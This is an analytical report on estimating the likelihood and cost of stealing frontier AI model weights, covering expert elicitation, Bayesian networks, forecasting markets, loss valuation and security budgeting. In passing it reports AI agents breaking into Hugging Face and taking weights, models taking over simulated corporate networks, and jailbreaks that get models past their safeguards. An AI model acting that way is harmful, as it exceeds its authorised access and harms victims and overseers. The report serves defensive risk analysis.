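Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting estimates from specialists. The analyst first splits the theft into concrete steps, such as getting into the developer's network, reaching the servers that hold the weights, and copying the file out before anyone notices. Experts then estimate the chance of each step, assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. If they settle on 40%, 30% and 50%, the estimated chance that the whole theft succeeds is 6%.

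Splitting a forecast into steps shows where experts disagree but also introduces errors. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that any list of steps leaves out some routes. Experts may also imagine different attacks at different steps, so multiplying their estimates gives a probability that describes no real attack. An analyst should therefore stop splitting when specialists know an attack's success rate better than they know how it works.

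Next, the experts practise giving ranges. They might give 90% ranges for 20 quantities that the analyst can look up. About 18 of those ranges should contain the true value. Most beginners get far fewer right and learn to widen their ranges.

Murray and colleagues use the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each question, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the probability that the true value falls within that range. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer alone again. The discussion brings out facts that only some of them knew, and answering privately in the second round makes it easier to disagree with the most senior person in the group.

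The analyst then has to combine the answers, and may favour experts with a good record. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts also answer test questions, and the analyst favours those whose ranges are both accurate and narrow. Nobody can write test questions about past thefts of model weights, so the analyst would have to use related ones, such as how long intruders went undetected in past break-ins by states. Experts who do well on those may not be good at judging whether a state could copy two terabytes out of a data centre.

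Even when every expert counts equally, the method of pooling their answers affects the estimate. If three experts put the yearly chance of a theft at 1%, 5% and 30%, the median is 5% and the mean is 12%. Using the mean instead of the median more than doubles the expected annual loss. The mean also depends mostly on the expert who said 30%, who may be badly wrong or may be the only one who has seen classified reports. The analyst should therefore publish the individual answers along with the pooled one.

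### A Bayesian network with three nodes

A Bayesian network can combine the probabilities that experts supply and update them as evidence arrives. The network is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow represents an influence. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes with arrows pointing to it.

A small network for weight theft could have the nodes "state operation", "theft" and "alert", with an arrow from each to the next. Suppose experts put the chance of a state operation against the developer this year at 20%, and the chance that such an operation ends in theft at 30%. For simplicity, we assume nobody else attempts a theft. The developer's monitoring raises an alert about a large outgoing transfer in 60% of years with a theft and 5% of years without one.

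| | Before any evidence | After an alert | After a year with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a state operation | 20% | 52% | 17% |
| Chance of a theft | 6% | 43% | 2.6% |

Before any evidence, the probability of a theft is 20% × 30%, or 6%. The probability of a true alert is 6% × 60%, or 3.6%, and the probability of a false alarm is 94% × 5%, or 4.7%. After an alert, the probability of a theft is therefore 3.6 / 8.3, or 43%. An alert also makes a state operation more likely, although no arrow connects those two nodes directly.

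In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose much larger networks for deciding when an AI model's contribution to cyberattacks becomes intolerable. Their paper, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses phishing to show how to build one. Analysts would break a threshold down into measurable variables, such as the quality of AI-written malware, and estimate the probabilities from tests, incident records and expert opinion.

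In this scheme, an expert's opinion counts as a number of imaginary observations, and a more confident expert gets more of them. The half a theft in the Jeffreys prior works similarly. Suppose an expert puts a state's chance of success at 30%, and the analyst treats that as three successes in ten imaginary operations. If hired testers then fail in all five attempts, the estimate falls to 3/15, or 20%. If the opinion counted as 100 operations, the same tests would lower it only to 29%. The weight the analyst gives an opinion can therefore affect the estimate more than the evidence does.

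Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the data needed to validate such a network do not yet exist. They suggest several partial checks, including whether specialists find the structure plausible, whether it leaves out important variables, and whether the network predicts new incidents. Only the last check compares the network's probabilities with later events, and there are no confirmed weight thefts to compare them with.

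### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted attacks

The most detailed attempt to apply these methods to AI and cyberattacks comes from the research organisation SaferAI. Its method, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe, has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage per success.
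3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose AI tests whose results say something about each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could pass a given test.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

The result is a distribution that supports statements of the form "an X% chance of more than $Y in annual damage".

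*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs (OC1) to espionage by leading states (OC5). The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different security experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

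The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some of this is unavoidable, because a probability, unlike a number of attackers, is capped at 100%. Expert estimates for weight theft would probably show the same pattern.

Experts whose best guesses are far from everyone else's should usually give wider ranges, but not all of them took the disagreement into account. The correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of their guesses from the group's average had a mean of 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

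On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the humans' figure for how much AI raises total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more, perhaps only because they were all the same model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Prophet Arena*, leading language models forecast world events about as accurately as prediction markets. But people can check the answers to those questions, so the result is weak evidence about how well a model can estimate the number of spies.

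The espionage scenario is the closest to weight theft, and its result is the least convincing. It implied that the AI of October 2025 would reduce the expected damage from OC5 espionage. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder the attackers. But part of the apparent fall in risk came from their ranges, which were narrower and more symmetric than the starting estimates. That change lowers the mean of a skewed distribution even if the best guess stays the same.

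SaferAI also tested whether a human reviewer would notice bad numbers. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers catch gross errors, but it does not show that the other nine probabilities were right. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and they expect the method to understate total risk when damage is heavy-tailed.

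The "state of the art" in these models is already out of date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that the UK AI Security Institute has since found that two newer AI models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, can consistently take over a realistic simulated corporate network, an attack that would take human experts several working days.

### What carries over to weight theft

SaferAI and the Berkeley researchers model attacks that people carry out with AI, not the theft of AI. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also models such attacks. It separates attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage, and draws on a pilot survey of security experts and strong forecasters. None of these projects estimated the probability that someone will steal a model's weights.

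The procedure could be applied to weight theft almost unchanged. An analyst could use the same four-number questions to ask about the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, success at each step and damage per theft. Some of the estimates of how much AI helps an attacker might also apply, since weight thieves and ransomware gangs both have to get into a network.

SaferAI took its starting values from police reports, security companies and past cases, then asked experts how far AI would change them. Experts on weight theft could not use these values and would have to estimate their own, which is much harder. An expert who is told that 5% of ransomware attempts succeed can argue about whether AI raises this to 8% or 15%. For weight theft, experts might disagree about whether to start at 1% or 50%.

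### Published forecasts of weight theft

Several people have already published forecasts without building such a model. The best known is in AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of how AI might develop. Its security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), describes China stealing the leading American company's most advanced model in early 2027. The theft is one event in a story, so it comes without a probability. Dean also reports "strong consensus" in an anonymous poll of security professionals on whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and takes this as a sign that current security falls far short.

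Dean's definitions are more useful to an analyst than the date because they require a company at a given security level to have a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal the weights in under two months. RAND says "likely" without giving a probability. Dean also assumes that about 0.5% of American employees with access to a company's most sensitive information are leaking it to China, based roughly on the share of spies among key staff of the Manhattan Project. For 500 people, that is two or three at any time. The earlier illustration of one attempt per 5,000 employees a year gave 0.1 attempts a year for a group of that size. The two figures measure different things, since leaking secrets is easier than taking weights, but they show how widely reasonable starting assumptions can differ.

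Other forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, and Manifold, where people bet with play money. Their questions differ in what counts as a yes:

- Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) concerned a leak or hack of OPT-175B, a Meta language model, before 2023.
- Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier AI lab…* covers both thefts and leaks before 2030.
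- Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* requires a successful theft before 2030 by a sophisticated Russian attacker. The developer must have annual revenue above $500m, and the model must have used more than 10^26 calculations in training. A government, the victim, a major security company or a detailed press investigation must publicly name the Russians, and a security company's report also needs confirmation in a major news outlet.
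- Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models…* requires Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic to disclose a cyberattack and say it believes the attacker stole proprietary weights. The deadline is the end of 2026.
- Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"…* asks whether the AI agents behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face took any OpenAI weights.

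The last column below converts each open-ended forecast to a constant yearly rate.

| Event | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability | Implied events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B leaked or hacked | 2022 | 57 | 1% | Not applicable |
| Any frontier lab's weights stolen or leaked | December 2024 | 6 | 65%* | 0.21 |
| Russian theft, publicly attributed | December 2025 | 3 | 50% | 0.17 |
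| One of four labs announces a theft | May 2026 | 36 | 41% | 0.82 |
| OpenAI weights taken in the Hugging Face incident | September 2026 | 14 | 7% | Not applicable |

*Metaculus labelled this figure a forecast of the crowd's median, so it may not be the median itself.

The forecasts are hard to reconcile. An announcement by one of four labs is a much narrower event than any theft or leak at any frontier lab, yet its price implied about four times as many events a year. Different people made the two forecasts 17 months apart, and the risk may have risen in between, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

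The announcement market's 41% also fits poorly with the public record. It implies that each of the four labs would announce thefts at a rate of about 20% a year, which is above the 15% upper bound from twenty developer-years without a known theft. One automated trader put the probability at 18%, or about 8% a year per lab, pointing out that an attacker would have to succeed and take the weights rather than something else, and that the lab would then have to admit it. No lab had announced such a theft by 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline.

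The 50% for a Russian theft means very little, because Manifold's markets start at 50% by default and only three people had traded in this one, with 107 units of play money in the market. The resolution rule is also so strict that a real Russian theft could easily count as a "no" if nobody traced it.

Forecasters gave a 1% chance that someone would leak Meta's OPT-175B in 2022, and nobody did. About two months after the deadline, someone leaked LLaMA, which Meta had also shared with selected researchers. Anyone who had applied the 1% figure to LLaMA would have been badly misled, though the leak does not prove that the figure was too low for OPT-175B.

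### Whether a weak number beats none

The consultant Douglas Hubbard has made the best-known case for using numbers even when data are scarce. In *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016), Hubbard and Richard Seiersen argue that a measurement only has to reduce uncertainty, not remove it, and that training can teach most people to give ranges that reflect how uncertain they are. Companies that refuse to estimate probabilities usually still rate risks as high, medium or low, which also involves guessing but doesn't show readers what the guesses are.

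Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage does not rise, its makers know they have to revise it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to test.

Critics reply that a long calculation can make guesses look like knowledge. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's work, argued that multiplying many small estimates is less informative than asking experts directly about the damage, because the number of attacks may rise steeply once they become profitable. Cox objects to treating attempts and success as separate for the same reason. SaferAI accepts that its models leave out the link between the two, so the criticism is fair for weight theft, where a few attackers choose their targets carefully. Asking experts directly would avoid the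 faulty multiplication, but it would also hide which assumption they disagree about.

People can also change what a number means when they repeat it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how a report on an expert panel presented a figure as the probability of rapid AI progress, when the survey had asked what share of panel members would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone could just as easily misreport Manifold's 50% as "experts see an even chance of a Russian theft".

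The evidence on experts' accuracy gives the critics some support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a model scored 33% on one set of the test's questions. Experts who underestimate AI this badly may also underestimate what attackers can do with it.

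Forecasts of rare events are hard to check. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of skill. Nobody will know for decades whether 0.3% was right. Forecasts of weight theft have the same problem. Suppose one expert puts a developer's yearly risk at 1% and another at 5%. The chance of seeing no theft in 20 developer-years is 82% if the first expert is right and 36% if the second is. A record of no thefts would therefore favour the lower estimate by only 2.3 to 1, even if every theft would have become public.

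Comparisons can still be useful when estimates of the absolute risk are unreliable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the same biosecurity experts thought that combining safeguards would bring the risk almost back to its starting level. A government can act on that judgement without knowing whether the starting level is 0.3% or 0.1%, as long as the safeguards are cheap enough.

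In its post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI compares its models to WASH-1400, a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety, and expects its own first estimates to be just as imperfect. WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review panel found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. A year later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. American commercial reactors had by then run for about 500 reactor-years in total, so the study's rate implied about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown by that point.

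But the study also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. In the Three Mile Island accident, a stuck valve let coolant escape and operators misunderstood what was happening. A regulator who had ignored the study's total risk estimate and acted on its ranking of causes would have been better prepared. An estimate of weight theft risk could likewise be wrong by a factor of ten and still identify the weakest step in a developer's defences. Such an estimate is useful if it includes the experts' ranges and reasons, and if nobody treats the total as a measured rate.

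## What a theft would cost the developer and everyone else

Estimating an expected annual loss also requires an estimate of what one theft would cost. This cost is unusual because the developer still has the model afterwards and can keep selling access to it. Much of the damage would also fall on people who have never dealt with the developer, so analysts need separate estimates for the developer and for everyone else.

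### What the developer would pay

Lost productivity, one of the Open Group's six forms of loss, would be small unless the developer shut down its own service, because a model keeps running while somebody copies it. But a company that finds an intruder close to its weights may have to take servers offline to search them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, at more than $65bn. At that rate, each day offline would cost about $180m in sales, more than twice the $78m GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

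After a theft, the developer would have to pay for investigators, lawyers and new security equipment. No AI developer has published figures for these costs, but they would probably be much lower than those of the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which had cost the company about $1.4bn by the spring of 2019. The Equifax thieves took the records of some 147 million people, many of whom had legal claims, and a theft of model weights would not create nearly as many claimants.

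Replacing the weights costs nothing, because the original file is still on the developer's servers.

Fines depend on where the developer operates. The European Union can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the AI Act. On $65bn of revenue, the maximum would be about $2bn. California's law limits penalties to $1m per violation. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a broader rule than California's that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. People harmed by a stolen model might also sue the developer, but no court has decided such a case.

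Lost competitive advantage and damage to reputation both lead to lost sales. A bank that cancels its contract because it no longer trusts the developer's security can't cancel it again to switch to a cheaper stolen copy, so an analyst should count each lost customer only once.

### Three valuations of the same weights

An analyst could value the lost sales using the model's training cost, the developer's lost income, or the fall in the company's market value.

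Training cost is the easiest of these to find and the most misleading. The developer keeps its copy after a theft, so it doesn't have to pay to train the model again. Its actual loss can be lower or higher than the training cost. If someone stole the original GPT-4 in December 2026, OpenAI would lose almost no sales, because better models are free to download. But a new model that cost $200m to train might earn several billion dollars, so the developer could lose more than $200m if it were stolen. Training cost is more useful for estimating what a thief saves, but only if the thief has the chips and skill to train a similar model.

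Lost income is the profit the developer would have made without the theft, minus the profit it actually makes. To estimate this, the analyst has to assume what the thief does with the weights. Some customers may run the model themselves if a criminal publishes the weights, but the developer loses no customers if an intelligence service keeps them secret.

A fall in company value reflects all the future losses investors expect, but investors can misjudge those losses. Equifax's shares lost about a third of their price, roughly $6bn, in the eight days after it disclosed its breach, and had recovered by mid-2019. Part of any fall would reflect what the theft revealed about the company's management, which has little to do with the value of the weights. An undisclosed theft would not move the share price, and a company without traded shares has no daily price. Since a share price already reflects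 expected income, adding lost income to the fall in company value would count the same loss twice.

### How the loss shrinks as rivals catch up

A developer can charge extra for a model only while customers cannot get something similar for free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

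Other measures give longer lags, especially for hacking:

| Source | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month average comes from Epoch AI's index of model capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that the gap had narrowed. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Barry assessed GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

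Suppose a new model initially earns its developer an extra $600m of profit a month because nothing comparable is free, and this premium falls steadily to zero over six months as open models catch up. The premium then totals $600m × 6 / 2, or $1.8bn. If the developer loses 20% of the remaining premium when a thief publishes the weights, a theft on release day costs it $360m.

| When the theft happens | Open models catch up in 3 months | Open models catch up in 6 months |
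|---|---|---|
| Release day | $180m | $360m |
| 1 month later | $80m | $250m |
| 3 months later | $0 | $90m |

Halfway through the lead, a theft would cost the developer a quarter of what it would have on release day, because both the monthly premium and the time left have halved. Some customers would stay even after an equal open model appeared, out of habit or because they like the service. The analyst can leave out the income from them, since the developer would keep most of it after a theft too.

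If this model cost $1bn to train and the company is worth $500bn, the training cost is about three times the largest loss in the table, and a 5% fall in the company's value ($25bn) would be about 70 times that loss. Lost income is the best of these three measures for a model on public sale because it is the only one that depends on the model's remaining lead and on what the thief does.

The lead depends partly on how well developers prevent distillation. In July 2026 Anthropic said that distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If developers stopped it, open models would probably fall further behind, and stolen weights would keep their value longer.

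A state that copied the weights and used them in secret would take no sales from the developer, and if nobody noticed the theft, the developer would not pay for a response either. The attackers most likely to succeed may therefore cost the developer least, which gives it less reason to spend on security than the public would like.

### Misuse without safeguards

For the public, the cost of a theft is the harm people do with the stolen model minus the harm they would have done with the best model otherwise available to them. Suppose criminals with open-weight models cause $2bn of damage a month, and a leaked frontier model would raise this to $2.5bn until open models caught up six months later. Criminals would cause $15bn of damage in that time, but only $3bn of it would be due to the theft. If one gang stole the model and kept it private, the added damage would be much smaller.

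A successful ransomware gang could afford the computing power to run a stolen model. A two-terabyte model fits in the memory of 16 chips that hold 141 gigabytes each. Renting them at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $35,000 a month. The gang would still need targets, a way to collect ransoms and people who could direct the model.

Supervision may be a bigger obstacle for criminals who don't have the weights. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but the only case involving the stronger Fable or Mythos models was a distillation campaign. This is consistent with the checks on those models keeping criminals away, though Anthropic could report only the misuse it noticed.

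A thief with stolen weights would have uninterrupted help with biological weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. A customer could get around the safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its restrictions, but Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic also removed some dangerous material from its training data, but concedes that a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo this with further training.

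The same report describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants using Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, without safeguards averaged 63%, and those with only the internet averaged 25%, but all of them made critical errors. Anthropic has since judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The thief would also need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety tests exaggerate how far a lack of hands-on skill would stop an attacker. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. That case is better evidence about chemistry than about viruses, because an explosive does not need to be infectious.

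The length of such a project also limits how much harm a theft adds. If building a weapon takes a year and open models match the stolen one after six months, the theft gives the attacker only a six-month head start.

### A rival state's gains

Anthropic worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Stolen weights would let that government match the developer but not surpass it. Based on Raschka's figures, stealing a released model would save China about three months, or less if Chinese companies have better unreleased models.

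A state that stole a model would avoid the cost of training it but would still have to pay to run it. If 16 chips can serve 50 AI agents at once, 100,000 agents would take 32,000 chips. China could probably find that many, but a poorer state might have to limit the model to a few important tasks, such as finding software flaws for its spies.

Analysts have no good way to price a shift in military power, so a dollar estimate would mostly reflect the value they assumed. They would do better to report how many months of lead the theft would remove and let governments judge what those months are worth.

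A state or a competing company could also use the model to speed up its own AI research. Banerjee's essay gives the example of a future model that makes research five times as fast. A lab using it for six months would do two and a half years' work, a gain of two years. Over the same period, a model that doubled the speed of research would save the lab six months, and one that increased it by 10% would save about 18 days.

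According to thezvi, Anthropic believes that AI is making its progress less than twice as fast. A thief would probably gain less from the same model, because AI research also requires chips for experiments. Banerjee adds that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how to train one. A model trained on its developer's internal documents might be an exception, since the thief could question it about them.

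### Models that are not for sale

The valuations fail for Anthropic's Model 2, an internal model the company does not plan to release. It has no paying customers for a thief to take, so a method based only on sales would value it at zero.

The developer would still lose income from future products. Axios reports that Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. A thief could use it for the same purposes, and the developer's next models would face stronger competition. The analyst would have to estimate that loss before those products exist, which is much harder than estimating lost sales of a current one.

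The size of Model 2's lead is also unclear. It is 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. It is much further ahead on Anthropic's test of how well a model can replace the company's researchers. Thezvi suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not give the model a full range of general skills. The one-month figure would probably be too low for a thief who wanted the model for research.

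In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. A thief with the same model could have it look for the weaknesses again, even if the methods are not stored in the weights. The thief would already know there was something to find, but would need computing power and perhaps a cryptographer to guide the search.

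The harm from such a theft would shrink on a different schedule from lost sales. A stolen model would stop adding to the danger once other models could find the same weaknesses, or once defenders had replaced the vulnerable cryptography. Banks and governments might take years to replace it, so the danger could last much longer than three months. Replacing it also would not protect encrypted messages that attackers had already recorded.

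### Anthropic's estimate for novel biological weapons

Anthropic is the only developer that has published probabilities for the steps that lead to a catastrophe. In February 2026 it described three steps by which a novel chemical or biological weapon could do far more damage than Covid-19: a well-resourced group tries to design the weapon, succeeds, and then uses it or lets it escape. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave a probability range for each step, according to thezvi. The last two rows below multiply these probabilities together.

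| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A given group makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| The group uses the weapon or lets it escape, per decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three steps, for one group | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three steps, for ten groups | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

Anthropic treated 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate and cited others as low as 1 in 20,000. The three ranges produce exactly these totals if there are ten groups.

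Thezvi thinks several of the figures are too low. If large states believed they could succeed, far more than 10% of them would try. Anthropic's February report cites credible evidence of secret weapons programmes. If two of the ten groups were certain to try, then at the high figures for the other steps, those two alone would contribute 2 × 10% × 20%, or 4% per decade, which is twice Anthropic's total for all ten. But an existing programme doesn't necessarily count as an attempt, because it may have more modest aims than a weapon far worse than Covid-19.

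Thezvi also objects that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, and that 5% to 20% is very low for a weapon that could escape by accident. Even without AI, thezvi would put the total higher than Anthropic does. These objections greatly affect the result, because doubling the estimate for any one step doubles the total.

Because none of the three probabilities concerns theft, an analyst also has to estimate how much a stolen model would raise the risk and for how long. The table uses a 10% increase for six months, chosen only for illustration. The damage figure is $138tn, ten times an International Monetary Fund estimate of the output lost to Covid-19. The middle row is the geometric mean of the other two.

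| Chance of a catastrophe per decade | Expected damage per year, from all causes | Expected damage added by one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $0.7bn | $35m |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14bn | $0.7bn |
| 1 in 50 | $276bn | $14bn |

An analyst who thinks the three rows equally likely would put the average added damage at about $4.8bn, with 95% of it coming from the last row. In that row, the theft adds only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic pandemic, but that chance accounts for $14bn of expected damage, roughly 40 times the developer's largest loss in the earlier example. This is an extreme form of the heavy-tail problem, because no past theft or past use of such a weapon could help an analyst choose between the rows.

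With less exotic weapons, too, nobody would die in most years, but the toll in a few would be enormous. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%. That adds an expected 12,000 deaths a year, or about $100bn in damage. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million per epidemic. Six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave similar median estimates, though all of them were very uncertain.

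Anthropic's August report contains no similar breakdown for cyberattacks, and Thezvi found it odd that the company left them out of its main threats. Their cost would be easier to estimate than that of novel weapons, because insurers and police already have records of losses from ordinary attacks.

### Whether open models make the added harm small

A theft may not change much if people can download an equally capable model a few months later. Banerjee uses this argument to doubt that other states would pay much for stolen weights. When Anthropic first decided that a model needed stronger protection against misuse for weapons, Lawfare similarly argued that many other developers would soon reach the same capability, and that nobody could count on them to take the same precautions. Securing one company's weights would then delay attackers only briefly.

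The argument is strong for the general abilities of released models, which open models match within about three months. It is weaker for hacking, where the lag is roughly twice as long. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The argument is weakest for unreleased models, because nobody outside the developers knows how far ahead they are.

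Counting only the harm that a theft adds can justify bad decisions if every developer does it. Suppose five developers hold equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 30% chance of losing its weights. The first leak causes $10bn of harm, and later ones add nothing. A theft from one developer adds harm only if the other four models are still secure. The chance of that is 24% (0.7^4), so the developer could reasonably put the expected added harm of a theft at $2.4bn. If all five relaxed their security for this reason and the chance of a leak rose to 60% each, the expected added harm per theft would fall to about $0.3bn, but the total expected harm would rise from $8.3bn to $9.9bn.

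Anthropic's February report considers both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. An estimate of weight theft should also include both.

People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more when a capability spreads. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Anthropic expects the imbalance to be especially bad in biology, where an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

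The value of protecting a short lead depends on how long defenders need to fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in hospital software, and hospitals take four months to fix it. If attackers have to wait six months for an equally capable open model, the hospitals finish in time. If someone steals the weights and publishes them on the first day, the hospitals are exposed for all four months. With a three-month lead, they would be exposed for one month without a theft, and a theft would add three more. For a flaw that takes two years to fix, a three-month lead would prevent only an eighth of the exposure.

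## From an estimate to a security budget

The example below combines attempts, success probabilities and the cost of a theft into one estimate that an imaginary developer could use to set its security budget. Every input is illustrative, and several could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### A complete estimate

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Thefts a year | Expected annual loss at $5bn per theft |
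|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 10 | 0.05% | 0.005 | $25m |
| Insiders | 0.1 | 5% | 0.005 | $25m |
| States, standard operations | 1 | 2% | 0.02 | $100m |
| States, top-priority operations | 0.04 | 50% | 0.02 | $100m |
| Total | | | 0.05 | $250m |

This developer should expect one theft every 20 years, and has about a 5% chance of at least one in any given year.

The figure of 0.04 assumes that a leading state makes the developer a top-priority target once every 25 years. If a state does so every two and a half years, the frequency is 0.4, and the total rises to 0.23 thefts a year, the annual chance of a theft to about 21%, and the expected annual loss to $1.15bn. Only a few governments know which frequency is closer to the truth, and the public record gives little indication. If 30% of thefts became public, the chance that none of five such developers would have a known theft in four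 years would be 74% at the lower frequency and 25% at the higher one.

A tenfold error in the number of criminal or insider attempts would matter much less, raising the annual chance of a theft only to 9%. A tenfold error in the number of standard state operations would matter as much as one in the top-priority row, but an analyst can at least compare the number of standard operations with the total number of operations that states run.

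The 2% success rate is also optimistic because it assumes the developer has protection close to SL4. In the earlier illustration, states had at least a 22% chance of success against a company near SL3. Using 22% in the third row alone would raise the total to 0.25 thefts a year.

A loss of $5bn would probably require several bad consequences at once, such as ten days offline, a fine near the European maximum, lost sales and an expensive investigation. If thefts by states cost only $500m each, because the states keep the model to themselves, the expected annual loss falls from $250m to $70m. For simplicity, the calculations below use $5bn for every theft.

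### The Gordon-Loeb model

An expected loss of $250m a year does not justify a security budget of $250m, because no budget removes the whole risk and each extra dollar usually buys less protection than the one before. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out where a company should stop. Their model has one company, one period and one threat. The company faces a loss *L* that occurs with probability *v* under its existing security. If it spends an extra amount *z*, the probability falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). The company chooses *z* to maximise

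[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

A company should weigh the reduction in expected loss from security spending against its cost, and keep spending until one more dollar reduces expected loss by only one dollar.

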